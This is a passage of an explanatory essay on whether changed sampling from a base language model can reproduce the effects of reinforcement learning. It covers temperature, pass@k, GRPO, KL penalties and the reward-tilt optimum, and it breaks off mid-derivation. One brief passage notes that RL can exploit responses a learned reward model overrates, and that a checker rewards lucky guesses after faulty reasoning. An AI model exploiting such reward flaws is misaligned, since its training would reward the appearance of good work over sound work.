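# Can changed sampling reproduce what reinforcement learning does to a language model?

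## Background: how a language model samples, and what reinforcement learning changes

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a typical vocabulary holds tens of thousands of them. Developers first train the network to predict the next token across a large body of text. Further training, called post-training, then makes it useful for particular work. Reinforcement learning (RL) is one post-training method. The model generates responses, a scoring procedure rates them, and training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring responses more likely. RL is now the main method for producing models that work through mathematics and programming problems step by step.

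RL usually does not change a model's vocabulary or architecture. The model is a probability distribution over texts both before and after training, and training changes the probabilities. So one can ask how much of that change could be reproduced without training, by sampling differently from the original distribution.

### From the next token to the whole response

Call the prompt x and the response y, a string of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on up to y_T. The model supplies the probability of each token given the prompt and everything generated so far. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole response:

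p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Here p is the base model, meaning the model before the RL training in question, though it may already have had other post-training. Karan and Du (2025) point out in *Reasoning with Sampling* that drawing one token at a time from these conditional distributions is equivalent to drawing a whole response from p. Sampling therefore doesn't require listing every possible response, which would be infeasible.

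A long response has a tiny probability even when each of its tokens is likely. If a response has 500 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9 given the tokens before it, the whole response has a probability of about 10⁻²³. Performance therefore depends on the total probability of all correct responses, which we call s. A model with s = 0.3 on a problem solves it in three attempts out of ten on average, but it will almost never produce the same correct solution twice.

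### Greedy decoding and temperature

A decoding rule is the procedure that turns next-token probabilities into text. Suppose the text so far is "The soup was" and only three tokens can follow: "hot" with probability 0.5, "cold" with 0.3 and "salty" with 0.2. Plain sampling picks one at random with those probabilities. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, here "hot", so repeated runs give the same text. Greedy decoding can miss the most likely full response, because a likely first token may lead to many continuations that are each unlikely. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) note in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that finding the most likely sequence is computationally intractable.

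Varying the temperature covers the range between these rules and also extends beyond plain sampling. The network's last layer outputs a score u, called a logit, for each token, and the standard conversion makes each probability proportional to exp(u). Sampling at temperature T uses exp(u/T) instead. This is the same as raising every next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1, because exp(u/T) equals exp(u) raised to the power 1/T. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, so the three probabilities become 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing each by their sum, 0.38, gives the third row below.

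| Decoding rule | "hot" | "cold" | "salty" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 0.415 | 0.322 | 0.263 |
| Temperature 1 (plain sampling) | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.658 | 0.237 | 0.105 |
| Temperature 0.25 | 0.866 | 0.112 | 0.022 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Changing the temperature T does not change how the tokens rank by probability. A low temperature widens the gaps between their log-probabilities, and a high temperature narrows them. Greedy decoding is the limit as T approaches zero. Temperature acts on each next-token distribution separately, which is not the same as raising the probability of each whole response to a power.

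Other rules cut off unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens. Nucleus sampling, proposed by Holtzman and colleagues, keeps the smallest set whose probabilities reach a chosen total. With a total of 0.8, "salty" drops out, and "hot" and "cold" rescale to 0.625 and 0.375. Researchers often combine these settings. For example, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a temperature of 0.6 and a nucleus total of 0.95 for both base models and RL models. So even an ordinary comparison of a base model with an RL model usually compares two distributions that a decoding rule has already altered.

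### One step of reinforcement learning

In RL terms, the language model is a policy, which assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. A training step goes roughly as follows.

1. Take a prompt and sample several responses from the current model, say eight.
2. Score each response. Suppose two are correct and receive a reward of 1, while the other six receive 0.
3. Compare each reward with the group's average, here 0.25. The two correct responses come out at +0.75 and the six wrong ones at −0.25. This difference is called the advantage.
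4. Adjust the weights a little, so as to raise the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lower the probability of those with a negative one.

In practice a step covers many prompts at once. The next step then samples again from the altered model.

For the fourth item, the training program computes the gradient of each response's log-probability, which is the direction in which small changes to the weights would raise it fastest. It multiplies each gradient by the response's advantage, adds up the results and moves the weights a short distance in the resulting direction. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so training reinforces every token in a correct response equally, including any false starts and detours before the right answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) contrasts RL, which tunes at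 the level of the whole response and also supplies negative examples, with instruction tuning, an earlier stage of post-training that teaches a model to predict each next token of example texts.

RL directly adjusts the probabilities of only the responses sampled during training, so it can't directly reinforce a good response that is never sampled. But the model uses the same weights for all prompts and responses, so adjusting the probability of one response also shifts the probabilities of many others, including responses to prompts outside the training set.

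### Where the reward comes from

For many purposes, no program can compute the quality of a response, so developers use human judgement instead. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked people to pick the best of four continuations. They then trained a separate network, the reward model, to predict those choices, and used its scores as the reward for RL. This approach is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, used the same approach, but its labellers ranked four to nine responses to a prompt. Its reward model gives each response a score, and the difference between two responses' scores represents the log odds that a labeller would prefer the first to the second.

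When a program can check an answer, it can replace the reward model. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an openly documented post-training recipe, named this variant reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For school mathematics problems, its checker compares the final number in the response with the known answer. For instruction following, a program tests whether the response meets a stated constraint. A correct response receives a fixed reward, and any other response receives zero.

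A learned reward only approximates what people want, so RL can find responses that the reward model overrates. It is far harder to get a wrong final answer past a checker, but the checker doesn't assess the reasoning, so a lucky guess after faulty reasoning gets full reward. The two rewards also tend to be used for different purposes. Lambert describes preference training as mainly changing style, with a smaller gain in capability, and RLVR as a way to improve performance in domains where answers can be checked.

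With a reward of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, the average reward on a problem is s, the probability that one attempt succeeds. RLVR with no other terms in its objective therefore pushes up the success rate of a single attempt. This objective does not depend on how the model spreads its probability among the correct responses, so a hundred different correct solutions receive the same total reward as one correct solution repeated a hundred times.

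### GRPO and the KL penalty

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which computes advantages by subtracting the group's mean reward from each response's reward, as in the eight-response example, and then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO uses the group's mean as its estimate of the expected reward, whereas the older algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a second large network to estimate it.

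In the example, the division turns +0.75 and −0.25 into about +1.73 and −0.58. Some implementations leave the division out, including the one in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026). The paper also points out that, with or without the division, if every response in a group fails or every response succeeds, all the advantages are zero and the group contributes no learning signal. GRPO and RLVR are separate ideas, though they often appear together. *DeepSeekMath* ran GRPO on scores from a learned reward model, and *Tulu 3* ran RLVR with PPO.

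A KL penalty penalizes the model for moving away from a reference, usually the model before RL. It subtracts β × log(π(y | x) / p(y | x)) from the reward, where π is the model in training and p is the reference. Averaged over responses from π, the penalty equals β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, so a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference.

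A response that has become ten times as likely as under the base model, for instance, incurs a penalty of 2.3β. Ziegler and colleagues included the penalty to preserve some variety in the output and to keep the policy in the region where the reward model's scores are still valid. In their style experiments, it also had to keep the text coherent and on topic, since the labellers judged only the style. The penalty also gives the RL problem an exact solution, which is the base model's distribution reweighted by exp(reward/β).

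Actual training runs fit that description to varying degrees. *DeepSeekMath* uses a β of 0.04 and places the penalty in the training loss instead of the reward. Its iterative version also resets the reference to the current model at the start of each round, so the total distance from the original model can keep growing. The GRPO baseline in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) also uses a β of 0.04, but it measures the departure from the snapshot that generated the latest responses, so the penalty limits each update but not the overall drift. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues train with no KL penalty, and Yue and colleagues describe the term as optional in RLVR.

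### Counting successes: pass@1 and pass@k

Researchers usually report how well a model does on a set of problems as pass@1, the share of problems solved when the model gets one attempt at each, averaged over repeated sampling. Pass@k is the share solved by at least one of k sampled responses. For a single problem with success probability s per attempt, k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − s)^k, so

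pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)^k

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) illustrate how much difficulty varies within a benchmark, using three programming problems with s values of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The formula gives a very different curve for each.

| Success rate per attempt (s) | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
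| 0.17 | 0.170 | 0.845 | 1.000 |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.049 | 0.394 |
| Average of the three | 0.358 | 0.631 | 0.798 |

The hardest problem contributes almost nothing to the average with a single attempt, but with a hundred attempts it is the only one of the three that still affects the score. Pass@1 and pass@k for large k are therefore sensitive to different problems, and a change to a model can raise one while lowering the other.

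The formula applies to each problem separately, so it can't be used with an average over problems. Putting the average pass@1 of 0.358 into it would predict a pass@10 of 0.988, far above the true 0.631. Chen and colleagues show that the formula also gives a biased result when s is estimated from a limited number of samples. They instead draw n responses, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that k of the n, picked at random, include at least one of the c. For one correct response in 200 and k = 100, that chance is exactly 0.5, whereas putting the estimate s = 1/200 into the formula gives 0.394.

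Pass@k measures whether a model can produce a correct response in k attempts, and it assumes that a person or program can recognise that response. A user who needs one answer still has to select it from the k. A claim about what a model can solve also needs to state k, because pass@k loses its meaning as k grows without limit. Plain sampling gives every token a probability above zero, so any answer that can be written down will eventually appear. Yue and colleagues remark that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct answer, given an astronomical number of attempts.

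### Two places to change the distribution

RL and decoding rules both change the distribution of a model's outputs. RL changes the model's weights, which takes computation mostly during training, and ordinary sampling then produces the new distribution. A decoding rule leaves the weights unchanged and acts during generation, so any extra computation it needs is repeated for every response.

In simple cases, changing the model and changing the sampling procedure can have the same effect on the output. Ziegler and colleagues wanted a lower temperature, T, throughout their experiments, so they divided the starting model's logits by T. Ordinary sampling from the modified model was then equivalent to sampling from the original at temperature T. RL makes much more complicated changes than division by a constant, and whether some decoding rule could produce them from the base model is a question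 for mathematics and experiment.

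## What the claim says, and what would count as reproducing the effect

On one reading, the claim that changed sampling can reproduce the effect of RL is trivial because it is true of every model. Suppose, for simplicity, that a base model can give only three responses to some problem.

| Response | Base model | RL model | Weight (RL / base) | Base squared, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.30 | 0.90 | 3.00 | 0.196 |
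| B (wrong) | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.133 | 0.783 |
| C (wrong) | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.022 |

Multiplying each base probability by its weight gives the RL model's probability exactly. In general, if π is the RL model,

π(y | x) = p(y | x) × w(y | x), where w(y | x) = π(y | x) / p(y | x)

This only requires that p is above zero wherever π is. Plain sampling from a language model meets that condition, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Invisible Leash?*, though nucleus sampling and other cut-off rules can break it. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, express the same identity in terms of reward. Any fine-tuned model is the exact optimum of RL with a KL penalty if the reward is β × log(π/p). That holds even for a model trained purely by imitation, and would hold for one trained to give wrong answers.

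No experiment could count against a statement like that, and it doesn't help anyone sample. Computing w requires the RL model, and anyone who has the RL model can sample from it directly. Even if the weights were known, sampling could be impractical. The simplest exact method, rejection sampling, draws a response from the base model and accepts it with probability w divided by the largest weight. In the table the largest weight is 3, so the method needs three draws on average for each response it accepts. But if RL makes each token of a 500-token response just 10% more likely, the weight of that response is 1.1⁵⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10²⁰, and the method needs at least that many draws on average.

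The claim can be tested once its proponent says what the weights may depend on, how much computation the sampler may use, and which features of the RL model's output the sampler has to match.

### Where the weights come from

In the strongest version of the claim, the weights depend only on the base model's own probabilities. The last column of the table, for example, shows the result of squaring each probability and rescaling. The best-known attempt to do this for whole responses is Karan and Du's power sampling. They report single-attempt results on a par with RL, without training or any external signal. If that held generally, the reward would have added no information that the base model's likelihoods lacked, and RL would only be a way to produce good responses with less computation. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) explain in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* that developers could then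 get the same gains from better inference, but the gains would level off at a point set by the quality of pretraining. If the reward does contribute something further, its design remains central.

A more likely response isn't necessarily correct. In the table, squaring lowers the correct response's probability from 0.30 to about 0.20, because the base model gives a wrong response a higher probability. Two responses with equal probability under the base model also always get equal weights, even if only one is correct. Whether this version works therefore has to be tested, and the results may differ between easy and hard problems.

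A weaker version of the claim allows the sampler to use a reward or an answer checker during generation. With a perfect checker, the sampler could draw from the base model in the table until response A appears. This would take 3.3 draws on average and succeed more often than the RL model, whose success rate is 0.90. Success would show that the base model produces good responses often enough to find them within the budget. It would not show whether the base model can distinguish good responses from bad ones, because the checker supplies during generation the information it would otherwise have supplied during training.

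A checker that relies on a known answer can't help with a problem whose answer nobody knows, whereas the RL model can attempt that problem without a checker. Learned reward models and test suites for programs don't have this limitation. With those, the main difference is that RL computes the reward during training, while sampling computes it again for every response.

Finally, the weights can come from the RL model itself. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, let the base model write a response but substitute the RL model's token at about 4% of positions. Mitchell and colleagues take the change that fine-tuning makes to a small model's log-probabilities and add it to those of a larger base model. Both methods can run only after the training has been done, so neither could show that training was unnecessary. They can show where its effect lies, for instance in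 a small share of the tokens, or in an adjustment that carries over from one model size to another.

### What has to match

Most comparisons use pass@1, which can be the same for two different policies. Suppose a benchmark has two problems. One policy solves each problem half the time, while another always solves the first problem and never the second. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5. With ten attempts per problem, the first policy reaches 0.999 and the second is still at 0.5.

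A milder version of this happens with real models. On 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, Zhang and colleagues found that pass@1 was 19.8% for a 4-billion-parameter RL model and 19.0% for their token-substitution method. With 256 attempts per problem, the substitution method solved 67.5% of the problems and the RL model 61.4%. The substitution method's responses were also more varied, with an average of 9.7 distinct openings among 16 responses to a problem, compared with 3.2 for the RL model. A researcher looking only at pass@1 would call this a close reproduction, but one who cares about variety would say that the method reproduced the gain from RL while avoiding some of the loss of variety.

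Equal pass@k is not enough to show that sampling has reproduced the effect of RL, because the two models may be solving different problems. In one comparison by Wu and colleagues on a set of language tasks, a 7-billion-parameter base model and its RL counterpart each solved 12 questions, but had only 10 in common.

The strictest test compares the model's output distributions before and after RL. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess because the legal moves in a position can all be listed, while whole responses are too numerous. They trained a 50-million-parameter model on human games, then on example reasoning traces, and then with GRPO on chess puzzles. For each position, they estimated the probability of every legal move before and after RL, averaging over 128 sampled reasoning traces. They then looked for the power α to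 which the earlier move probabilities should be raised to best match the later ones.

After 750 steps of RL, the best single power was 1.35. A power above 1 means RL had, on average, made the model favour its preferred moves more strongly. But raising the earlier probabilities to that power removed only 17% of the difference between the two distributions. With a separate power for each position, the median share removed was 49%. So sharpening was part of what RL did to this model, but a single power described the whole change poorly. The model is tiny and the test covers moves, not the reasoning text before them, so we shouldn't assume these percentages apply to large language models.

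Comparing response length and style is an easier way to check whether two methods reach the same accuracy in the same way. On AIME, Zhang and colleagues' base model averaged 3,248 tokens per response and the RL model averaged 6,504. The RL model also used the word "Wait" 5.7 times per response, against 0.3 for the base model. A sampler could match the RL model's accuracy with short responses that contain no self-checking. That would be an improvement for someone who only wants answers, but weak evidence that the sampler and RL do the same thing.

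Performance on kinds of task that the RL didn't train on is harder to interpret. RL on mathematics may improve a model's programming, worsen it or leave it unchanged. A sampler that relies only on the base model's probabilities has no training domain. If it beats a mathematics-trained RL model on programming, the reason may only be that the RL transferred badly. The fair comparison would be with a model trained by RL on programming.

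### The recovery rate

A common summary is the share of RL's gain in pass@1 that another method obtains, which Zhang and colleagues call the recovery rate:

recovery rate = (method's pass@1 − base pass@1) / (RL pass@1 − base pass@1)

In their main experiment, each method produced 1,920 responses, 16 to each of the 120 AIME problems. The base model scored 10.00% (192 correct), token substitution 18.44% (354) and the RL model 19.32% (371). The recovery rate is therefore (354 − 192) / (371 − 192) = 162/179, or 90.5%.

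The rate is negative if a method does worse than the base model and above 100% if it does better than the RL model. It is less precise than it looks because it divides one difference by another. The 90.5% rate, for example, has a 95% interval of 77.0% to 108.6%. The rates of separate methods can't be added, because two methods may fix the same failures.

The recovery rate also depends on the choice of baseline. Zhang and colleagues' base score comes from sampling at a temperature of 0.6. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, the same base model scored 9.58% with sampling in one set of runs and 13.33% with greedy decoding, while the RL model scored 22.92%. By the formula, greedy decoding alone counts as recovering 28% of RL's gain. This figure may be mostly luck, because it comes from a single greedy run in which each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. Still, a sampling method with a recovery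 rate of 30% on such a benchmark might be doing no better than greedy decoding, which takes almost no extra computation.

### Existing ability or new ability

The technical claim is part of a disagreement about what RL does. One hypothesis is that the base model already produces the right solutions and RL makes them more frequent. A result from Wu and colleagues fits this hypothesis well. On a hard graph-colouring task, a 1.5-billion-parameter model after prolonged RL answered 96% of questions correctly at the first attempt, compared with 12% for its base model. With 2,048 attempts per question, both reached 100%.

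The rival hypothesis is that RL gives the model abilities it lacked. *KARL* (2026), which describes RL for agents that search for information, explains how the predictions differ. If RL only makes existing solutions more frequent, the best score among k attempts should improve for small k and hardly change for large k. If RL adds ability, the score should improve at every k. The trained agent's best score in two attempts was higher than its base model's best in sixteen, and *KARL* takes this as evidence of new ability. But sixteen is a small number of attempts. If Wu and colleagues had stopped there, they could not have seen whether the base model would eventually catch up on graph colouring.

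Part of the dispute is about how to distinguish a new ability from an amplified old one. Suppose RL raises the success rate on a problem from 0.0001 to 0.3. With 16 attempts, the base model has a 0.16% chance of solving it and the RL model a 99.7% chance, so RL looks like it has created a new ability. With 100,000 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves it too, and the same training looks like amplification of an existing ability. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) defines a model's "accessible support" as the behaviours it can produce in practice within finite budgets. This set depends on the base model, the decoding rule, how success is recognised and the computation allowed. The paper calls training elicitation if it reweights behaviours within the set and creation if it changes the set, and either could raise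 a benchmark score.

Both hypotheses can also be true of a single training run. In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, RL on easy puzzles mostly strengthened correct moves the model already ranked among its top three. On hard puzzles, it more often raised the probability of correct moves that had started below 5%, but it also more often reinforced wrong moves the model already preferred. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found a threshold in a small artificial environment where the agent had to learn to switch after its own failures. RL reinforced the agent's old habits when too few groups of attempts were likely to contain a success with the new action. Above the threshold, the agent discovered the action and applied it generally. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on chance, so relying on a single training run could have led to the wrong conclusion in either direction.

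The word "sharpening" can also cause confusion because it has two senses. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any concentration of probability on solutions that are already readily available, including concentration caused by a reward. The RL model in the table at the start sharpens in this sense, since the base model already gave the correct response 30% of the time. But sharpening in the narrower sense, where the base model's own likelihoods determine which responses become more probable, would have made the correct response rarer. So it is possible that RL adds no ability and that a sampler without a reward still can't reproduce its effect.

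## The optimum of reinforcement learning is a reweighted base model

When the RL objective includes a KL penalty of strength β, the optimal policy is the base model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Any RL model is a reweighting of its base model if the weights can be anything, but here a simple formula determines them. This reward tilt depends only on the base model, the reward and β, all of which exist before training starts, so a sampler could aim for the same distribution as RL. It is less clear whether RL training itself reaches that distribution.

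### Deriving the reward tilt

Take a single prompt and leave it out of the notation. RL with a KL penalty looks for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / p(y) )

where both sums run over all possible responses. The first sum is the average reward, and the second is the KL divergence from the base model. Finding the maximum takes three steps.

1. Write the reward as a logarithm, r(y) = β log exp(r(y)/β), and merge the two sums. This gives J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [p(y) exp(r(y)/β)] ).
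2. The product in square brackets isn't a probability distribution, because it doesn't sum to 1 over all responses. Call its sum Z and define p_β(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, which does sum to 1.
3. Replace the product with Z × p_β(y) and take Z out of the sum. The result is J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ p_β).

Z doesn't depend on π, so the policy can affect only the last term. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The reward tilt p_β is therefore the only optimum. The proof in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) assumes only that the reward has an upper limit and that the base model gives every response a nonzero probability.

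The last formula is also useful when the policy can't match p_β exactly. A network can represent only some distributions, and the best of these under J is the one with the smallest KL(π ‖ p_β). This is the reverse KL divergence, which averages over responses from the policy being trained. It penalizes a policy heavily for producing responses that are rare under p_β, and much less for leaving out some of the responses that p_β would produce.

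### The tilt as Bayesian inference

The result is older than large language models. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) reviews work that treats choosing actions as inference. That work adds an imaginary yes/no variable for whether the behaviour was optimal, and sets the probability of "yes" to exp(reward), with rewards of at most zero. Conditioning on "yes" gives each course of action a probability proportional to its original probability times the exponential of its total reward.

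*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) applies this to language models. The base model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence and the reward tilt is the posterior. For example, if the reward is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive and β is 1, the posterior is the base model's distribution over texts, given that the text is inoffensive.

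On this view, defining the target distribution and sampling from it are separate problems. RL handles the second by variational inference, which adjusts an easily sampled distribution until it is close to the target. Decoding-time methods use sampling algorithms instead, and the simplest that Korbak and colleagues mention is rejection sampling. If they are right, RL and changed sampling approximate the same distribution, and either can fail because the target was badly chosen or because the approximation is poor.

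Tilting whole transcripts gives the optimum only if the model writes the whole transcript. Levine shows that the inference is exact when every action has a single possible result, as when a model adds a token to a text. An agent that uses outside tools also faces chance events. Suppose it can take a safe option with a reward of 0.5, or a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. The base model chooses each option half the time, and β is 0.1. Tilting whole transcripts puts 98% of the probability on the gamble, because winning transcripts get a huge weight, although the agent can't control whether it wins. The best policy depends on the average rewards, 0.5 and 0.4, and gambles only 27% of the time. Levine obtains this policy by holding the environment's probabilities fixed. Most direct comparisons of RL with sampling use mathematics problems, so they avoid this complication.

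### A right/wrong example

If the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, the tilt multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, exp(1/β). Suppose a base model can give three responses to a problem. A and B are correct and have probabilities of 15% and 5%, while C is wrong and has a probability of 80%. If β is 0.5, the factor is e², or about 7.39.

| Response | Base model | Base × weight | Reward tilt |
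|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.15 | 1.108 | 0.487 |
| B (correct) | 0.05 | 0.369 | 0.162 |
| C (wrong) | 0.80 | 0.800 | 0.351 |
| Total | 1.00 | Z = 2.278 | 1.000 |

The success rate rises from 20% to 65%. A is still three times as likely as B, because both get the same reward. The objective at β = 0.5 ranks four possible policies as follows.

| Policy | Average reward | KL from base model | Objective J |
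|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.200 | 0 | 0.200 |
| Reward tilt | 0.649 | 0.474 | 0.412 |
| Only correct responses, A and B at 3:1 | 1.000 | 1.609 | 0.195 |
| Always A | 1.000 | 1.897 | 0.051 |

At this β, a policy that is always correct scores slightly lower than the base model. Removing the last wrong responses requires moving far from the base model, and the penalty for that outweighs the extra reward.

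For any β, the odds of a correct response (its probability divided by the probability of a wrong one) increase by a factor of exp(1/β). Here they go from 0.25 to 1.85. The same β can therefore change the probability of a correct response by very different amounts on different problems, depending on how likely the base model was to answer correctly.

| Success rate of base model | Tilt, β = 1 | Tilt, β = 0.5 | Tilt, β = 0.25 | Tilt, β = 0.1 |
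|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 35.5% | 99.6% |
| 20% | 40.5% | 64.9% | 93.2% | 99.98% |
| 50% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 98.2% | 99.995% |
| 90% | 96.1% | 98.5% | 99.8% | 99.9995% |

Dymetman suggests choosing a target success rate and calculating β from it. For a target of 90%, β should be 0.23 if the base model succeeds 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. Developers would first have to estimate the base model's success rate, for instance by checking a batch of its responses.

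### As the penalty goes to zero

As β shrinks toward zero, the probability of wrong responses under the tilt also approaches zero, while the correct ones keep their relative probabilities. In the example, A approaches 75% and B approaches 25%. The limit is the base model conditioned on being correct, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. Of all the distributions that contain only correct responses, it has the smallest KL divergence from the base model. That divergence is log(1/s), where s is the base model's success rate, so perfect accuracy requires only a finite divergence.

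Reverse KL can't be used to train directly towards the filtered model, without β, because the filtered model gives wrong responses a probability of exactly zero. KL(π ‖ filtered model) is therefore infinite for any policy that gives even one wrong response positive probability, as a standard language model always does. The divergence in the other direction, KL(filtered model ‖ π), averages over responses from the filtered model and is finite. Dymetman proposes objectives of that kind to preserve variety.

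If β is exactly zero, the objective no longer has a single optimum, as it does when β is small but positive. Without a penalty, J is the average reward, so "always A", "always B" and any mixture of the two all score 1. The outcome then depends on the algorithm, the starting point and the random samples drawn during training.

Two simple algorithms show how much this matters. Each can adjust the three responses' probabilities separately, and neither has a KL penalty.

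- One algorithm multiplies each response's probability by exp(step size × advantage) at every step, then rescales. A and B always have the same advantage, so they stay at 3:1 and the policy ends up at the filtered model. If training stops early, the result is exactly a reward tilt. After n steps of size η, it is the tilt with β = 1/(nη).
- The other follows the ordinary gradient of the average reward with respect to the logits, in very small steps. The gradient for each response is its probability times its advantage, so A gains faster than B. By the time the policy is correct 90% of the time, A is about 12 times as likely as B. At 99% the ratio is about 38, and it keeps growing without limit.

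So a run with no KL penalty can still produce the reward tilt, but it can also concentrate on whichever correct response was more common at the start. The base model affects the result in both cases, though the tilt describes only the first.

### From the optimum to actual training

Many RLVR runs have no KL penalty. Dymetman cites 2025 work that argues for dropping it because it is needlessly conservative for long chains of reasoning. Without the penalty, the derivation doesn't identify a target. The result is still some reweighting of the base model, but two equally correct responses may not have equal weights.

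Some runs use a penalty but update its reference model during training, as the iterative version of *DeepSeekMath* does. Suppose each round reaches its optimum and the next round uses the result as its reference. After two rounds, the total weight is exp(r/β) × exp(r/β), or exp(2r/β), the same as for a single round with half the β. With β = 0.5, the example goes from 20% to 65% in the first round and to 93% in the second. The nominal β therefore understates how far such a run can move from the original model.

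Even with a fixed reference, training can stop far from the optimum. Suppose the base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts. With a β of 0.05, the tilted model would solve it more than 99.99% of the time. But GRPO can learn from that problem only if a group of responses contains a success, which happens in about one in 1,250 groups of eight. If training samples ten groups for the problem, they will almost certainly contain no success. Training on other problems may raise the model's chances, but the formula doesn't give the size of that effect. When β is small, the optimum is a model that almost always solves any problem the base model solves occasionally, and a real training run shouldn't be expected to produce one.

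A policy can also score close to the optimum and still match the target poorly. Dymetman gives an example with five possible responses, three of them correct. One policy is correct 93% of the time and stays close to the filtered model's proportions. Another is correct 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on one response. When β is below about 0.064, the concentrated policy scores higher, because its small gain in accuracy outweighs the large distortion among the correct responses.

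Dymetman then tested what happens when a model can't represent the target, using the 27 possible sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A sequence was correct if its first and last tokens matched, and the base model got this right about 35% of the time. But the trained policy's choice of third token depended only on the second, so it had no direct way to copy the first. With β = 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, such as 0-0-0. With β = 0.1, it put 97% on 0-0-0 alone. The filtered model gives about 49% of its probability to the other six correct sequences, which had almost no probability after training.

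The same restricted family did contain policies closer to the filtered model, but the closest by forward KL was correct only about 39% of the time. Large language models can look back at all earlier tokens, so they don't have this restriction. However, in Dymetman's test the policy also collapsed when it could represent the target, because the early steps pushed it towards a single sequence before it could get near the filtered model. Starting from a solution for a larger β greatly reduced the problem. This toy experiment shows one way that variety could be lost, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in practice.

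Some evidence also suggests that real training sometimes roughly follows the path of the tilt. Korbak and colleagues mention an earlier finding that the average reward in RLHF rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, which they say the Bayesian view had yet to explain. The tilt gives exactly this relation if rewards under the base model follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. It raises the average reward by σ²/β at a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ × √(2 × KL). A run that stops early might therefore resemble a tilt with a larger β. But the relation involves only two averages, which very different distributions can share.

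### Paying once or paying for every prompt

With a checker and enough computation, a sampler can reach the optimum of the right/wrong example without training. It can use rejection sampling, keeping every correct response and keeping a wrong one with probability exp(−1/β), which is 0.135 when β is 0.5. This takes an average of 3.2 draws per accepted response, or 5 to match the filtered model.

RL does most of this computation in advance, which statisticians call amortisation. Training fits a network once, and the network can then produce each approximate sample with the compute of one ordinary response. The sampler needs 2.2 extra draws for each response it delivers. If a training run takes as much compute as generating two million responses, training uses less compute overall after about 900,000 responses. The difference is larger on harder problems. If the base model succeeds once in a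 thousand attempts, the sampler needs a thousand draws on average for each correct response.

Amortisation in this sense changes only the amount of compute needed. But because all prompts share the same weights, training can also affect responses to prompts for which no reward is available. The formula doesn't cover these prompts, because it gives the optimum separately for each prompt that has a reward. The training objective contains no term for any other prompt, not even a KL penalty, so the RL model's responses to those prompts depend on how the network generalises.

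A sampler that needs a known answer can't be used on these new prompts, so the comparison is limited to samplers that use a learned reward model or only the base model's own probabilities. (If the reward is the log-probability itself, the tilt is a power of the base distribution.) This is also why results on new prompts are the most informative test of whether sampling can replace RLVR. If the RL model does better on them than a sampler without a checker, the equivalence at the optimum doesn't help the sampler.

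### Why the model's own samples help

If the base model and the reward determine the target before training begins, it isn't obvious why training should need samples from the model. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) study this question for human preferences in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. All the information about what people want is in a fixed set of comparisons between responses. Training a reward model on those comparisons can lose information but can't add any. The policy then generates new responses, but the reward model scores them, so this step adds no new human judgements either.

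There is also a method that skips both stages. Solving the tilt formula for the reward gives

r(y) = β log( p_β(y) / p(y) ) + β log Z

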